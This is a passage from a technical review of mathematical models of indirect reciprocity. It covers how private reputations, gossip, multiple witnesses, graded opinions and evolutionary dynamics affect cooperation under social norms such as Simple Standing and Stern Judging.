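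In a second version of the model, Kawakatsu and colleagues choose one person at random as a common source, and everyone else adopts that person's view with probability Q or keeps their own. Two people are certain to agree only if both adopted the source's view, so disagreement shrinks by the factor 1 − Q². The two versions are equivalent when τ = −log(1 − Q²). Matching τ = 1 requires Q = 0.795, which takes about 80 consultations about Ben instead of 10,000.

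The exponential in the gossip rule also depends on the strict alternation of observing and talking. If people did both at the same time, gossip would add a term τ(g − g2) to the equation for dg2/dt, with τ now the amount of gossip per unit of time. The stationary state would then satisfy

g − g2 = g(1 − g)/(1 + τ/2).

With τ = 1, the good fraction under Stern Judging would be 0.706 instead of 0.901. Opinions would then vary in age, and people would act on some before discussing them much.

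The rule assumes that people pass on opinions accurately. Kawakatsu and colleagues also let each retelling turn a good opinion into a bad one, or the reverse, with a small probability. If this probability is 0.25 per cent in either direction and 90 of 100 people initially see Ben as good, the expected number falls to 74 after 100 rounds of gossip. These errors pull g towards one half, so both g and g2 have to be recalculated after each period of gossip, and even unlimited gossip no longer produces full agreement.

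## Many witnesses to the same act

Suppose Ben refuses to help Dan in front of the whole street. The neighbours all judge the same refusal, though each relies on their own opinion of Dan and can make their own mistake. This is called simultaneous observation. Under solitary observation, Anna and Carla would have formed their opinions of Ben from two different encounters. Simultaneous observation makes opinions of Ben correlated, because he can lose almost everyone's good opinion with a single refusal.

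### Equations that never close

In a large population of discriminators where everybody watches every encounter, let p be a person's goodness, the share of the population that sees this person as good. Then g is the average of p over all people. Two random observers both see a person with goodness p as good with probability p², so g2 is the average of p².

Under Simple Standing, the equation for g is the same as for any other form of private assessment:

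dg/dt = (1 − e2) − 2(1 − e2)g + (ε − e2)g2.

With one observer per encounter, g2 settled at g², so we could solve the equation. When many people witness the same act, we need a separate equation for g2, which depends on how likely Anna and Carla are to both approve of Ben after he meets a recipient with goodness p.

- Ben helps with probability (1 − e1)p. Anna and Carla each approve unless they make an error, so both approve with probability (1 − e2)².
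- Otherwise Ben refuses. Each of them then approves with probability 1 − e2 − (1 − 2e2)p, and both approve with the square of that.

The chance that Ben refuses also contains p, so multiplying it by the square produces a term in p³. At the running error rates of 0.02, averaging over recipients gives

dg2/dt = 0.960 − 1.882g + 1.766g2 − 0.903g3,

where g3 is the probability that three random observers all see a random person as good. The equation for g3 contains g4, the equation for g4 contains g5, and so on without end. As Fujimoto and Ohtsuki (2022), in *Reputation structure in indirect reciprocity under noisy and private assessment*, point out, Okada and colleagues assumed a single observer in order to avoid this infinite set of equations.

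The correct value of g for a population in which everyone watches is 0.941. One could end the chain early by guessing g2, but setting it to g² gives the solitary answer, 0.833, and setting it to g gives the public answer, 0.962.

Scoring is an exception because its observers ignore the recipient's reputation. The equation for g therefore contains only g, and the equation for g2 contains only g and g2.

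### Following the whole distribution

Fujimoto and Ohtsuki address this by tracking the full distribution of goodness, φ(p), which gives the number of people with each value of p. They can then calculate all the averages g, g2, g3 and so on from it.

If the recipient has goodness p, a share p of the observers judge the donor's act as one towards a good recipient, and the rest judge it as one towards a bad recipient. The donor's new goodness is therefore a function, or map, of p, written C(p) for donors who helped and D(p) for donors who refused.

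| Norm | New goodness after helping, C(p) | New goodness after refusing, D(p) |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring | 1 − e2 | e2 |
| Shunning | e2 + (1 − 2e2)p | e2 |
| Simple Standing | 1 − e2 | 1 − e2 − (1 − 2e2)p |
| Stern Judging | e2 + (1 − 2e2)p | 1 − e2 − (1 − 2e2)p |

Suppose that 90 per cent of the street see Dan as good and everyone follows Simple Standing. Ben's goodness becomes 0.98 if he helps Dan and 0.98 − 0.96 × 0.9 = 0.116 if he refuses. His earlier goodness doesn't affect either result, because none of these four norms depends on the donor's earlier reputation.

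The equation for φ balances losses and gains, like the equation for g. In one unit of time, each person acts as donor once on average and loses their old goodness, which gives the term −φ(p). Each donor meets a recipient whose goodness p′ is a random draw from φ. With probability a(p′) = (1 − e1)p′ the donor helps and moves to C(p′), and otherwise the donor moves to D(p′). In a very large population this gives

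dφ(p)/dt = −φ(p) + ∫ [a(p′) δ(p − C(p′)) + (1 − a(p′)) δ(p − D(p′))] φ(p′) dp′,

where the integral runs from 0 to 1. The symbol δ stands for an infinitely narrow spike with an area of one, which places each donor at exactly the goodness that the map prescribes.

In Fujimoto and Ohtsuki's version, an intended refusal can also turn into help by mistake, so a(p) = (1 − e1)p + e1(1 − p). This changes how many people end up at each value of goodness but leaves the maps the same.

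### Why Simple Standing produces a ladder

We can find the stationary distribution by assuming that it consists of separate spikes and calculating the reputations donors end up with. Under Simple Standing, every donor who helps ends up with a reputation of 1 − e2, whatever people think of the recipient, which gives the first spike.

A donor who refuses someone on the first rung lands at D(1 − e2) = 2e2(1 − e2), which is close to zero. Nearly everyone sees the recipient as good and condemns the refusal. A donor who refuses someone on this second rung lands near the top again, because nearly everyone thinks the recipient deserved it. Applying D repeatedly gives the goodness of rung j:

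μj = [1 − (−(1 − 2e2))^j] / 2.

The odd rungs lie above one half and the even ones below, and both approach one half as j increases. The only way to reach a rung after the first is to refuse someone on the rung before it. Its share of the population is therefore the share on the previous rung times the chance that a recipient there gets no help:

q(j+1) = qj [1 − a(μj)].

At the running error rates, the first five rungs hold 99.9 per cent of the population.

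| Rung | Goodness | Share of people | The donor's last act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.980 | 0.923 | helped somebody |
| 2 | 0.039 | 0.037 | refused someone on rung 1 |
| 3 | 0.942 | 0.035 | refused someone on rung 2 |
| 4 | 0.075 | 0.003 | refused someone on rung 3 |
| 5 | 0.908 | 0.002 | refused someone on rung 4 |

The share on the first rung is also the cooperation rate, 92.3 per cent, because helping is the only way to get there.

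People reach the second rung either because they meant to help and failed, or because they are among the 2 per cent who mistakenly see a particular well-regarded person as bad and so refuse, in good faith, to help that person. The crowd can't tell these cases apart and condemns both.

A lenient norm can therefore leave some people worse off than a strict one. Every act that counts as good under Stern Judging also counts as good under Simple Standing, as do some others. Yet everyone has a goodness of about 0.5 under Stern Judging, while 3.7 per cent of people under Simple Standing have a goodness of only 0.039. Fujimoto and Ohtsuki explain that such low values are possible because many people have high goodness, and refusing to cooperate with one of them makes nearly everyone disapprove.

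### One peak for Stern Judging, two for Scoring

Under Stern Judging, apart from assessment errors, opinion of a donor who helps splits the same way as opinion of the recipient, and opinion of a donor who refuses splits the opposite way. If 90 per cent see Dan as good, Ben's goodness is 0.884 after helping him and 0.116 after refusing. Both values are 0.384 from one half, whereas Dan's was 0.4 from it, because assessment errors multiply the distance by 1 − 2e2 whether the donor helps or refuses.

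No act ever increases this distance, so everyone's goodness drifts towards one half. The stationary distribution is a single peak at 1/2, and neither error rate affects its position. The average squared distance from one half decays at the rate 4e2(1 − e2), or 0.078 at the running error rates. If everyone starts with a good reputation and the two error rates are equal, the good fraction follows

g(t) = 1/2 + (1/2)e^(−4e2(1 − e2)t).

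Under Stern Judging, agreement falls to 0.75 after 8.8 units of time and to 0.6 after 20.5, compared with 2.6 and 3.9 units when each encounter has one observer. One unit is again the time in which each opinion is updated once on average. Having many observers witness the same act slows the loss of agreement, but agreement still ends at the same level.

Other norms have the same problem as Stern Judging. Fujimoto and Ohtsuki (2023) found in *Evolutionary stability of cooperation in indirect reciprocity under noisy and private assessment* that four of the 16 possible second-order norms give everyone a goodness of 1/2.

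Under Scoring, both maps are constant, so donors who helped have goodness 1 − e2 and donors who refused have goodness e2, which gives two peaks. In the running example, 33 per cent of people are at 0.98 and 67 per cent at 0.02. If action errors can go either way, as in Fujimoto and Ohtsuki's model, each peak holds exactly half the population.

Shunning also produces a ladder, but everyone who refuses to help lands on the lowest rung, at e2, and can climb only by helping. Few recipients look good enough to get help, so 98 per cent of the population stay on that rung at the running error rates.

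### Peak widths and the test by simulation

In a finite population the spikes widen into bell curves. Each of the N observers makes assessment errors independently, so the share who judge a donor good varies by chance. This adds a variance of

s² = e2(1 − e2)/N

at every judgement. The donor also takes over some of the spread in the recipients' goodness, multiplied by the square of the map's slope. On the ladders of Simple Standing and Shunning, the variance of rung j is

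σj² = [1 − (1 − 2e2)^(2j)] / (4N).

For Scoring, the variance is s², because constant maps transmit none of the variation in their input. For Stern Judging, it is 1/(4N), the same as if each observer formed an opinion by tossing a fair coin. The peak widths are all proportional to 1/√N, so quadrupling the population halves them.

Fujimoto and Ohtsuki compared these formulas with simulations of 500 people, with both error rates at 0.1 and errors of action in both directions. They ran the simulations for 100 units of time and then averaged 1,000 snapshots. The formulas give the following values for this test.

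| Norm | Position of the main peaks | Share of people | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple Standing | 0.90, 0.18, 0.76 | 0.71, 0.13, 0.10 | 0.013, 0.017, 0.019 |
| Stern Judging | 0.50 | 1 | 0.022 |
| Scoring | 0.90, 0.10 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.013, 0.013 |

The calculated curves match the simulated distributions almost exactly for all four norms. The peaks are also visible in the image matrix. In a snapshot of 100 people, the matrices for Simple Standing and Scoring have clear vertical stripes because observers largely agree about each person, while the matrix for Stern Judging has no stripes.

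### Back to the good fraction and agreement

Once the distribution is known, g is the sum of each peak's share times its position, and g2 is the same sum with the positions squared. These are the first two moments of the distribution. For Simple Standing in the running example, g = 0.941 and g2 = 0.920. The table compares the good fraction under the three kinds of observation.

| Norm | g, one observer | g, everyone watches | g, public assessment | g2/g, everyone watches |
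|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring | 0.338 | 0.338 | 0.338 | 0.942 |
| Shunning | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.338 | 0.021 |
| Simple Standing | 0.833 | 0.941 | 0.962 | 0.977 |
| Stern Judging | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.962 | 0.500 |

Only Simple Standing benefits when everyone watches the same act, and it recovers most of what it lost when opinions became private. Under Scoring, the good fraction stays the same, even though people agree far more than they did with one observer, when g2/g was 0.338.

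Measuring g2 in a simulation requires a small correction. The average of p² includes cases in which the same observer has been picked twice, which raises the result slightly. Murase and Hilbe therefore calculate the chance that two different observers agree as

g2 = [(N − 1)⟨p²⟩ − ⟨p⟩] / (N − 2),

where the angle brackets stand for averages over people. Under Stern Judging with 100 people, the uncorrected average is 0.2525 and the corrected one is 0.25, the value for independent opinions.

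With no action errors and a small assessment error μ, the ladder for Simple Standing reduces to three rungs. A share 1 − 2μ of people have goodness 1 − μ, a share μ have goodness 2μ, and another share μ have goodness 1 − 3μ. If terms in μ² are ignored, the moments are

g = 1 − 2μ and g2 = 1 − 3μ, so g2/g = 1 − μ.

Under solitary observation, the good fraction is about 1 − √μ, which is a much larger loss when μ is small.

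| Assessment error μ | Bad opinions, public | Bad opinions, everyone watches | Bad opinions, one observer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | 4% | 12.5% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 3.1% |

The gap comes from how a mistake spreads. Suppose Anna alone wrongly sees Ben as bad. In one unit of time, she has about a 1/N chance of being his donor. If she is, she refuses to help, and nearly all N onlookers come to see her as bad. Her mistaken opinion therefore produces one further bad opinion on average, just as it does with a single observer.

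If everyone on the street thinks badly of Anna, Carla can refuse her and they will approve, so the chain stops. The original errors contribute a share μ of bad opinions, and the people who lose their good reputations as a result contribute another μ, for a total of 2μ. With a single observer, however, the next refusal usually looks unjustified, so the chain continues.

### What if only some people watch?

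Most acts have some witnesses but not the whole population. In Murase and Hilbe's general version, each person sees a given act with probability q. When q = 1, everyone sees the act, as in the case above, and q = 1/N gives solitary observation. Murase and Hilbe use simulations for values in between.

A short calculation shows how q affects agreement. Anna's and Carla's current opinions of Ben come from the same act if both of them saw the latest act that either of them saw. The probability of this is

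q² / [1 − (1 − q)²] = q/(2 − q).

Two observers' opinions are independent if they come from different acts and everyone follows the same strategy. In the stationary state, g2 is therefore a weighted average of g² and M, the chance that two witnesses to the same act both approve. M has weight q/(2 − q). Because M contains g3, finding g requires a numerical solution, but the weight alone shows when solitary observation is a good approximation.

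If half the population sees each act, a third of all pairs of opinions come from the same act. If ten people in a town of 10,000 see each act, the share q is 0.001 and only one pair in 2,000 comes from the same act. This fraction depends on the share of the population that watches, so in a large town even acts with ten witnesses are close to the solitary case.

### Adding self-reputation for the leading eight

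Six of the leading eight norms are third-order, so the donor's earlier reputation also matters, and observers may disagree about that too. Fujimoto and Ohtsuki extend the method in two ways in their study of the leading eight.

The maps now depend on two numbers, the recipient's goodness p′ and the donor's goodness before the act, p″. The witnesses fall into four groups: a share p′p″ sees both people as good, p′(1 − p″) sees only the recipient as good, (1 − p′)p″ sees only the donor as good, and (1 − p′)(1 − p″) sees neither as good. The donor's new goodness is the average of the four groups' verdicts, weighted by their shares.

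Second, each person has a self-reputation s, which is 1 if they see themselves as good and 0 if they don't. Under two of the norms, whether Ben helps a bad recipient depends on his self-reputation. His goodness p doesn't determine s, because p is only the share of other people who see him as good, so the equations track the joint distribution of p and s. Under the other six norms, self-reputation doesn't affect what donors do.

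These equations have no exact solution in general. Fujimoto and Ohtsuki start from a flat distribution and repeat the update until the result stops changing. The computation this takes doesn't grow with the population size N, whereas a simulation's grows with N². With e1 = 0.03 and e2 = 0.1, the results match simulations of 501 people almost perfectly.

The eight norms, labeled L1 to L8 in the literature, fall into three groups based on two verdicts on donors who help a bad recipient.

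| Norms | Good donor helps a bad recipient | Bad donor helps a bad recipient | Cooperation rate when assessment errors are rare |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1, L3 (Simple Standing), L4, L7 (Staying) | good | good under L1 and L3, bad under L4 and L7 | close to 0.97, the maximum when e1 = 0.03 |
| L2, L5 | bad | good | about 0.8 |
| L6 (Stern Judging), L8 | bad | bad | at most 0.5 |

These verdicts affect whether disagreements spread. Suppose that Anna sees Dan as good, Carla sees him as bad, and Ben, whom both see as good, helps him. Under the first group of norms, both women approve of Ben, so they still disagree only about Dan. Under the other four norms, Carla disapproves, so they now disagree about Ben as well. L2 and L5 limit this spread because they approve of any help from a donor with a bad reputation. If Anna and Carla both see a donor as bad, they will both approve when he helps someone,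 even if they disagree about the recipient. L6 and L8 do not approve of all such help, so disagreements accumulate.

The four norms in the first group all have g = 1 − 2μ when there are no action errors and μ is small, although their smaller peaks are in different positions. But they resist unconditional helpers over a narrower range of benefit-to-cost ratios.

Staying is the norm most sensitive to the number of witnesses. In its leading-eight version without action errors, the good fraction is exactly one half at any assessment error rate when only one person observes each act. When everyone observes and the assessment error rate is 2 per cent, the good fraction is about 0.96. Staying is one of the best norms for a small community where everyone sees everything, but tests with single observers alone would have led a researcher to reject it.

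### Judging the recipient from the same act

The earlier equation for observers who judge the recipient as well as the donor assumed shared reputations. Yukari Jessica Tham and colleagues built a model in which these observers hold private opinions, as Kobe University (2026) reported in August. One rule for judging recipients that worked particularly well was "recipient image scoring", under which observers see a recipient as good if the donor helped and as bad if the donor refused.

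The maps suggest why this should help. A recipient who gets help ends up with goodness 1 − e2 and one who doesn't with e2, however divided opinion was before. Suppose that everyone watches, judges donors by Stern Judging and judges recipients by this rule, with the same assessment error for both. Let m be the average squared distance of goodness from one half. Each round now replaces the goodness of two people, and in the stationary state

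2m = (1 − 2e2)²(m + 1/4).

At the error rates used throughout this report, m is 0.214, compared with zero without the rule for recipients. The good fraction rises from 0.500 to 0.864, so Stern Judging becomes workable again without gossip or a central authority.

Tham's team also searched more than a million combinations of norms on the supercomputer Fugaku. They found 61 that were both highly cooperative and evolutionarily stable, and all 61 included some judgement of the recipient. Tham warns that judging recipients could also contribute to exclusion and bullying, if people treat someone badly because they see others doing so. Researchers don't yet know whether people form opinions of recipients in this way.

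## Graded opinions and graded help

In the models so far, each observer sees Ben as either good or bad, and each donor either helps or refuses. But Carla may think only fairly well of Ben, and Ben may carry only half of Anna's furniture. Lee, Murase and Baek (2021), in *Local stability of cooperation in a continuous model of indirect reciprocity*, let opinions and help take any value between 0 and 1. A donor who gives an amount a loses ca, and the recipient gains ba.

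### One equation for every pair

Let m_ki be observer k's opinion of person i, from 0 (entirely bad) to 1 (entirely good). Two functions replace the tables of actions and verdicts. The action rule β(m_ii, m_ij) is how much i helps j, based on i's opinions of himself and of j. The norm α(m_ki, a, m_kj) is k's new opinion of i, based on k's old opinion of i, the amount of help a, and k's opinion of the recipient j.

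To turn a good-or-bad norm into a graded one, Lee and colleagues keep its verdicts at the extremes and interpolate between them. If r is the opinion of the recipient, the action rule of a discriminator becomes β = r, and three familiar norms become

- Scoring: α = a
- Simple Standing: α = 1 − r + ar
- Stern Judging: α = 1 − a − r + 2ar.

Suppose Carla rates Dan at 0.5 and sees Ben give him 0.6 of full help. Her new opinion of Ben is 0.6 under Scoring, 0.8 under Simple Standing and 0.5 under Stern Judging.

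Each person sees a given act with probability q. Averaged over the recipients j whom i might meet, k's opinion of i changes in one unit of time to

m_ki(t + 1) = (1 − q) m_ki(t) + q × [average over j of α(m_ki, β(m_ii, m_ij), m_kj)].

In continuous time this becomes

dm_ki/dt = q × {[average over j of α(m_ki, β(m_ii, m_ij), m_kj)] − m_ki}.

As with F(g) − g, the change is the new opinion minus the old one. But each pair of observer and observed now has its own equation, because any two observers may rate Ben differently. A population of 100 needs 10,000 equations, counting people's opinions of themselves. The observation probability q multiplies the whole right-hand side, so it affects how fast opinions change but not where they settle. The equations don't include errors, which Lee and colleagues assume are rare, so that each error changes opinions slightly and the equations describe how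 opinions change afterward.

### How a small disagreement grows or dies

Ten thousand nonlinear equations are hard to solve in general but manageable near the state where everyone is fully good and helps fully. Let s_ki = 1 − m_ki be the shortfall in k's opinion of i. When all shortfalls are small, five slopes describe the norm and the action rule. Each measures how steeply an output falls when one input falls slightly below 1.

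| Slope | What it measures | Value for the leading eight |
|---|---|---|
| B_self | how much less donors help if they think less of themselves | 0 |
| B_recip | how much less donors help if they think less of the recipient | 1 |
| A_donor | how much an observer's old opinion of the donor lowers the new one | 0 |
| A_help | how much an observer marks a donor down for helping less | 1 |
| A_recip | how much an observer marks a donor down for fully helping someone the observer thinks less of | 0 for L1, L3, L4, L7; 1 for L2, L5, L6, L8 |

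Lee and colleagues write these slopes as B_x, B_y, A_x, A_y and A_z, in the same order. A disagreement then spreads as follows.

1. Donor i meets j and gives slightly less than full help. The missing amount is B_self s_ii + B_recip s_ij.
2. Observer k marks i down for the missing help, and perhaps also because of k's opinions of i and j. The new shortfall is A_donor s_ki + A_help(B_self s_ii + B_recip s_ij) + A_recip s_kj.
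3. Averaging over recipients and subtracting the old shortfall gives

ds_ki/dt = q × {A_donor s_ki + A_help B_self s_ii + [average over j of (A_help B_recip s_ij + A_recip s_kj)] − s_ki}.

This system has N² eigenvalues, but they take only four distinct values. Lee and colleagues found the pattern by computer algebra for two to five people and conjecture that it holds for any number. If none of the slopes is negative, the largest eigenvalue belongs to a disturbance in which everyone's opinion of everyone falls by the same amount s. Setting all the shortfalls equal to s gives ds/dt = qQs, where

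Q = A_donor + A_recip + A_help(B_self + B_recip) − 1.

Small disagreements die out exponentially if Q is negative and grow if it is positive. For the leading eight, Q equals A_recip, so the outcome depends on whether a good donor loses reputation by helping a bad recipient.

Suppose that all opinions fall from 1 to 0.9, so that donors give 0.9 of full help. Under Stern Judging, the new opinion is 1 − 0.9 − 0.9 + 2 × 0.81 = 0.82. The shortfall almost doubles, from 0.1 to 0.18, because observers mark donors down once for holding back help and again for giving so much to someone less than fully good. Under Scoring, the new opinion is still 0.9, and under Simple Standing it is 0.91.

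### When the slopes cancel

Q is zero for Scoring, L1, L3 (Simple Standing), L4 and L7 (Staying), so the linear calculation can't determine whether they recover. Lee, Murase and Baek (2022), in *A second-order stability analysis for the continuous model of indirect reciprocity*, therefore added the terms in s². For Simple Standing these give

ds/dt = −qs².

If q = 1, a shortfall of 0.1 takes 10 units of time to halve, and the next halving takes 20. L1 recovers twice as fast because bad donors help bad recipients under its action rule. For L4 the terms in s² cancel, and the s³ term explains the extremely slow recovery seen in simulations. If all opinions are equal, the interpolated formula for L4 gives ds/dt = −qs³ exactly, so with q = 1 a shortfall of 0.1 takes 150 units to halve. Under Scoring and Staying all the terms cancel, so a shared shortfall does not change.

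| Norm | Rate of change of a small shared shortfall, q = 1 | Where opinions settle |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | −2s² | 1 |
| L3 (Simple Standing) | −s² | 1 |
| L4 | −s³ | 1 |
| L7 (Staying), Scoring | 0 | wherever errors leave them |
| L2 | +s | 0.648 |
| L5 | +s | 0.618 |
| L6 (Stern Judging) | +s | 0.5 |
| L8 (Judging) | +s | 0 |

Slow recovery lets errors accumulate. If errors lower opinions at a steady rate ζ, the equation for Simple Standing becomes ds/dt = −qs² + ζ, and the shortfall s settles at √(ζ/q). With q = 1 and ζ = 0.02, the shortfall is about 0.14.

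The same square root appeared for good-or-bad opinions with one observer per encounter, because interpolation gives the average verdict when such opinions are independent. The averaged graded equations don't capture how Simple Standing benefits when many people witness the same act, because q changes only how fast the equations evolve.

### The benefit needed to deter stinginess

Suppose that Ben starts to give slightly less than everyone else, with a shortfall of H in each donation. He saves cH per donation. Observers' opinion of him falls until its shortfall s satisfies s = A_donor s + A_help H, so s = A_help H/(1 − A_donor). Others then reduce their help to him by B_recip s, which costs him b B_recip s. His stinginess leaves him worse off if

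b/c > (1 − A_donor)/(A_help B_recip).

The size of H cancels, and its cause makes no difference. Ben may be stingy, or he may judge others slightly more harshly than they judge each other and so help them less. The threshold is 1 for all the leading eight, but it has little practical meaning for the four with positive Q, because their fully cooperative state is unstable.

The threshold is high if observers hardly notice missing help (low A_help) or if donors hardly respond to reputation (low B_recip). Slow changes of opinion don't necessarily raise it. If each new opinion is half the old one and half a Simple Standing verdict, A_donor and A_help are both 0.5 and the threshold is still 1. A single stingy act then lowers the donor's reputation less at first, but the loss lasts longer.

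Graded norms can also be made less sensitive in small steps, but this raises the threshold. Lee and colleagues tested a milder Simple Standing in which A_help and B_recip are both 0.9. Q falls to 0.81 − 1 = −0.19, so when q = 1 a small shortfall halves every 3.6 units of time, however small it already is. The threshold rises to 1/0.81 = 1.23. In simulations of 50 people, half of whom judged others slightly more harshly, the measured threshold matched this value as long as observers made no errors. Perception errors raised the threshold, and when there were errors, having fewer observers raised it further.

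Without such errors, q, the probability of knowing someone's reputation, has no effect on the threshold. Under an older condition for Scoring, by contrast, cooperation thrives if q exceeds c/b. Lee and colleagues deliberately violated that condition, with q = 0.4 and c/b = 0.5, and players who followed Simple Standing still did better than the mutants. But those mutants followed close variants of the resident norm, so they were a much milder test than players who never help would be.

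Glynatsi and colleagues derive a condition equivalent to the threshold formula in a model with shared good-or-bad reputations, probabilistic verdicts and rare errors, provided that bad donors still help good recipients. In that model, 1 − A_donor is the chance that a bad donor who helps a good recipient becomes good again, A_help is the drop in a good donor's chance of a good verdict when they refuse a good recipient, and B_recip is 1. The graded model extends the condition to private opinions and partial help.

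The linear calculation also breaks down when Q is zero and mutants make up a noticeable share of the population, because the formulas for the shortfalls then divide by Q. Mun and Baek (2023), in *Second-order effects of mutation in continuous indirect reciprocity*, avoided this by making the norms slightly more generous and including second-order terms. In their approximation, all the shortfalls change by the same factor, so the threshold stays close to 1. Simulations of norms between Scoring and Simple Standing agreed with this result. The approximation failed, as expected, for the four leading-eight norms with positive Q, because small deviations grow too large for it to hold.

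### Averaging opinions before acting

When opinions are either good or bad, gossip can restore cooperation under Stern Judging by making people agree. *Making public reputation out of private assessments* (Mun, Le and Baek, 2024) studies a similar process with graded opinions, in which people replace their opinion of each person with a weighted average of everyone's opinions of that person.

The weights form a bi-stochastic matrix, a table of non-negative numbers in which every row and every column adds up to 1. Each row holds one person's weights, and because they add up to 1, the result is a weighted average. Because each column also adds up to 1, everyone has the same total influence, which keeps the population's mean opinion of each person unchanged.

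In the main example, people give weight θ to their own opinion and 1 − θ to the population's mean. Suppose three people rate Ben at 1, 0.9 and 0.5, and θ = 0.5. After one round of averaging, their ratings are 0.9, 0.85 and 0.65. The mean is still 0.8, but every difference between their ratings has halved. L rounds multiply the differences by θ^L, and if θ = 0, a single round produces full agreement.

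Of the four norms that approve when a good person helps a bad one, L1, L3 and L4 remain stable under this process and L7 remains neutral. Averaging removes disagreements between observers but doesn't change the mean, so it cannot reverse a fall in everyone's opinion of everyone, which is the disturbance that grows under L2, L5, L6 and L8. People who average their opinions agree sooner, but on the same value as before, such as 0.5 under Stern Judging.

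Gossip works better when opinions are either good or bad, because a copied opinion is still one or the other. When opinions are graded, gossip averages them, and people come to agree that a recipient is middling. A donor then gives that recipient half the full amount of help, which earns the donor a middling reputation too.

This failure depends partly on how the graded norm fills in the values between good and bad. The formula α = 1 − (a − r)² gives the same four verdicts as Stern Judging at the extremes, but observers fully approve of any donor whose help matches the recipient's reputation. If all opinions fall to 0.9, donors give 0.9 and regain a perfect reputation at once. However, A_help is zero under this formula, so the linear threshold is infinite and slightly stingy donors face almost no penalty.

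Averaging also weakens the defence against people who judge differently. If Ben judges slightly more harshly than his neighbours but adopts the average opinion before he acts, he helps as much as they do and earns the same payoff. Mutants like him can therefore spread by chance, which Mun and colleagues confirmed in simulations of 50 people, five of them mutants. Mutants who help less still lose whenever b/c exceeds the old threshold.

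### Far from full cooperation

The linear calculation shows that opinions under Stern Judging and Judging move away from full cooperation, but it doesn't show where they settle. The settling points in the table above come from a separate calculation, which assumes that everyone ends up with the same opinion of everyone. Opinions that can only be good or bad can settle at very different points from those in the table.

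Bae, Shimada and Baek (2025), in *Indirect reciprocity as a dynamics for weak balance*, consider populations in which everyone watches each act and errors are so rare that opinions settle before the next error. Under Stern Judging, people split into two hostile camps and see only their own camp as good. About half of all opinions are good, which matches the graded value of 0.5, although no single opinion is intermediate. Under Judging, a bad donor who refuses a bad recipient stays bad, so an enemy's enemy need not be a friend. More than two camps can then form, typically one large camp and many small ones, and about 30 per cent of opinions are good, whereas the graded calculation gives zero.

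The threshold for b/c is similarly limited, since it applies only to close variants of the resident norm. Lee and colleagues found that in a mix of L1 and L8, players who follow L1 do better only if they are the majority, so which norm wins depends on how common each is at the start.

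## From stationary reputations to evolved cooperation

A stationary state gives the level of cooperation for one fixed mix of strategies. With 20 per cent helpers, 10 per cent refusers and 70 per cent discriminators, people help in 80 per cent of encounters under Simple Standing with public assessment. If refusers earn more than other people, others may copy them, and this change in the mix alters both reputations and the amount of help. The benefit b and the cost c do not affect cooperation while strategies are fixed, but they determine which strategies spread.

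### Fast reputations, slow strategies

Most models use a separation of time scales, in which reputations settle quickly while strategies change slowly. Morsky and colleagues note that this keeps the mathematics tractable and lets a model include all the effects that a mix of strategies has on incentives through reputations. The calculation starts with a mix of strategies, finds the reputations it produces and the incentives that follow, updates the mix, and repeats.

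1. Solve the reputation equations for the current shares x, y and z.
2. Use the stationary reputations to calculate what each strategy earns.
3. Shift the shares slightly towards the strategies that earn more than average.
4. Return to step 1 with the new shares.

The usual rule for step 3 is the replicator equation,

dx/dt = x(πX − π̄), dy/dt = y(πY − π̄), dz/dt = z(πZ − π̄),

where πX, πY and πZ are the payoffs of helpers, refusers and discriminators, and π̄ = xπX + yπY + zπZ is the average. Time t now runs on the slow scale of strategies.

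Imitation can produce the replicator equation. Suppose two random people compare payoffs, and the chance of one copying the other rises in proportion to how much more the other earns. Helpers and refusers meet at a rate proportional to xy, so their meetings change the helpers' share of the population in proportion to xy(πX − πY). Meetings with discriminators change it in proportion to xz(πX − πZ), and the two terms add up to x(πX − π̄). *Evolution of social norms for moral judgment* derives the equation under different models of copying.

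### What each strategy earns

In one unit of reputation time, each person is donor once and recipient once on average. Every recipient can expect help from helpers, and from those discriminators who see the recipient as good. Helpers pay for every donation that succeeds, and discriminators pay only when they meet a good recipient. The payoffs are therefore

πX = (1 − e1)[b(x + z gX) − c]

πY = (1 − e1) b(x + z gY)

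πZ = (1 − e1)[b(x + z gZ) − c g].

In the worked mix under Simple Standing, the stationary values are gX = gZ = 0.963, gY = 0.135 and g = 0.880. With b = 3 and c = 1, they give the following payoffs.

| Strategy | Donations received | Donations given | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpers | 0.857 | 0.980 | 1.590 |
| Refusers | 0.289 | 0 | 0.866 |
| Discriminators | 0.857 | 0.863 | 1.707 |

The average is 1.600, so discriminators spread, refusers decline quickly and helpers decline slowly.

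The comparison between discriminators and refusers has a simple general form. Their reputations differ by (ε − e2)g, so their payoffs differ by

πZ − πY = (1 − e1) g [b z(ε − e2) − c].

Discriminators earn more when b/c exceeds 1/[z(ε − e2)], which is 1/(0.7 × 0.9408) = 1.52 in this mix. The good fraction g cancels out because both the cost of discriminating and the reputation gained by it are proportional to g, so the threshold is the same under Scoring, Shunning and Stern Judging. Under Staying, the gap in reputation does not depend on g, and the threshold falls to 1.32.

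Discriminators and helpers differ in what they do to bad recipients. With u and v again standing for the chance of a good verdict after meaning to help a bad recipient and after refusing one, the difference is

πZ − πX = (1 − e1)(1 − g)[c − b z(u − v)].

Under Simple Standing, u equals v, so discriminators always earn slightly more than helpers, because they have the same reputation and don't lose payoff by helping bad people.

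### Tipping points

For given b and c, discriminators out-earn refusers when their share z exceeds c/[b(ε − e2)], which is 0.354 for b/c = 3. In a population of only discriminators and refusers, discriminators take over if their share starts above 0.354 and disappear if it starts below. The same norm, error rates and payoffs can thus lead to a cooperation rate of 0.942 or zero.

Predicting a single cooperation level then requires an assumption about the starting mix of strategies. *Indirect Reciprocity with Environmental Feedback* weights the cooperation rate of each end state by the share of starting mixes that lead to it. In this two-strategy contest, discriminators win from 64.6 per cent of the possible starting shares, so the weighted average is 0.646 × 0.942 = 0.61, which may not match the cooperation level of any actual population.

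When helpers are also present, comparing payoffs at one moment may not be enough to predict the end state. Suppose b/c is 1.4 in the worked mix. Refusers now earn the most, 0.404, against 0.337 for discriminators and 0.219 for helpers. But the average is only 0.320, so the discriminators' share also grows, while the helpers' share shrinks. Under the replicator equation, the discriminators' share eventually passes the new threshold of 0.76, after which they earn the most and take over.

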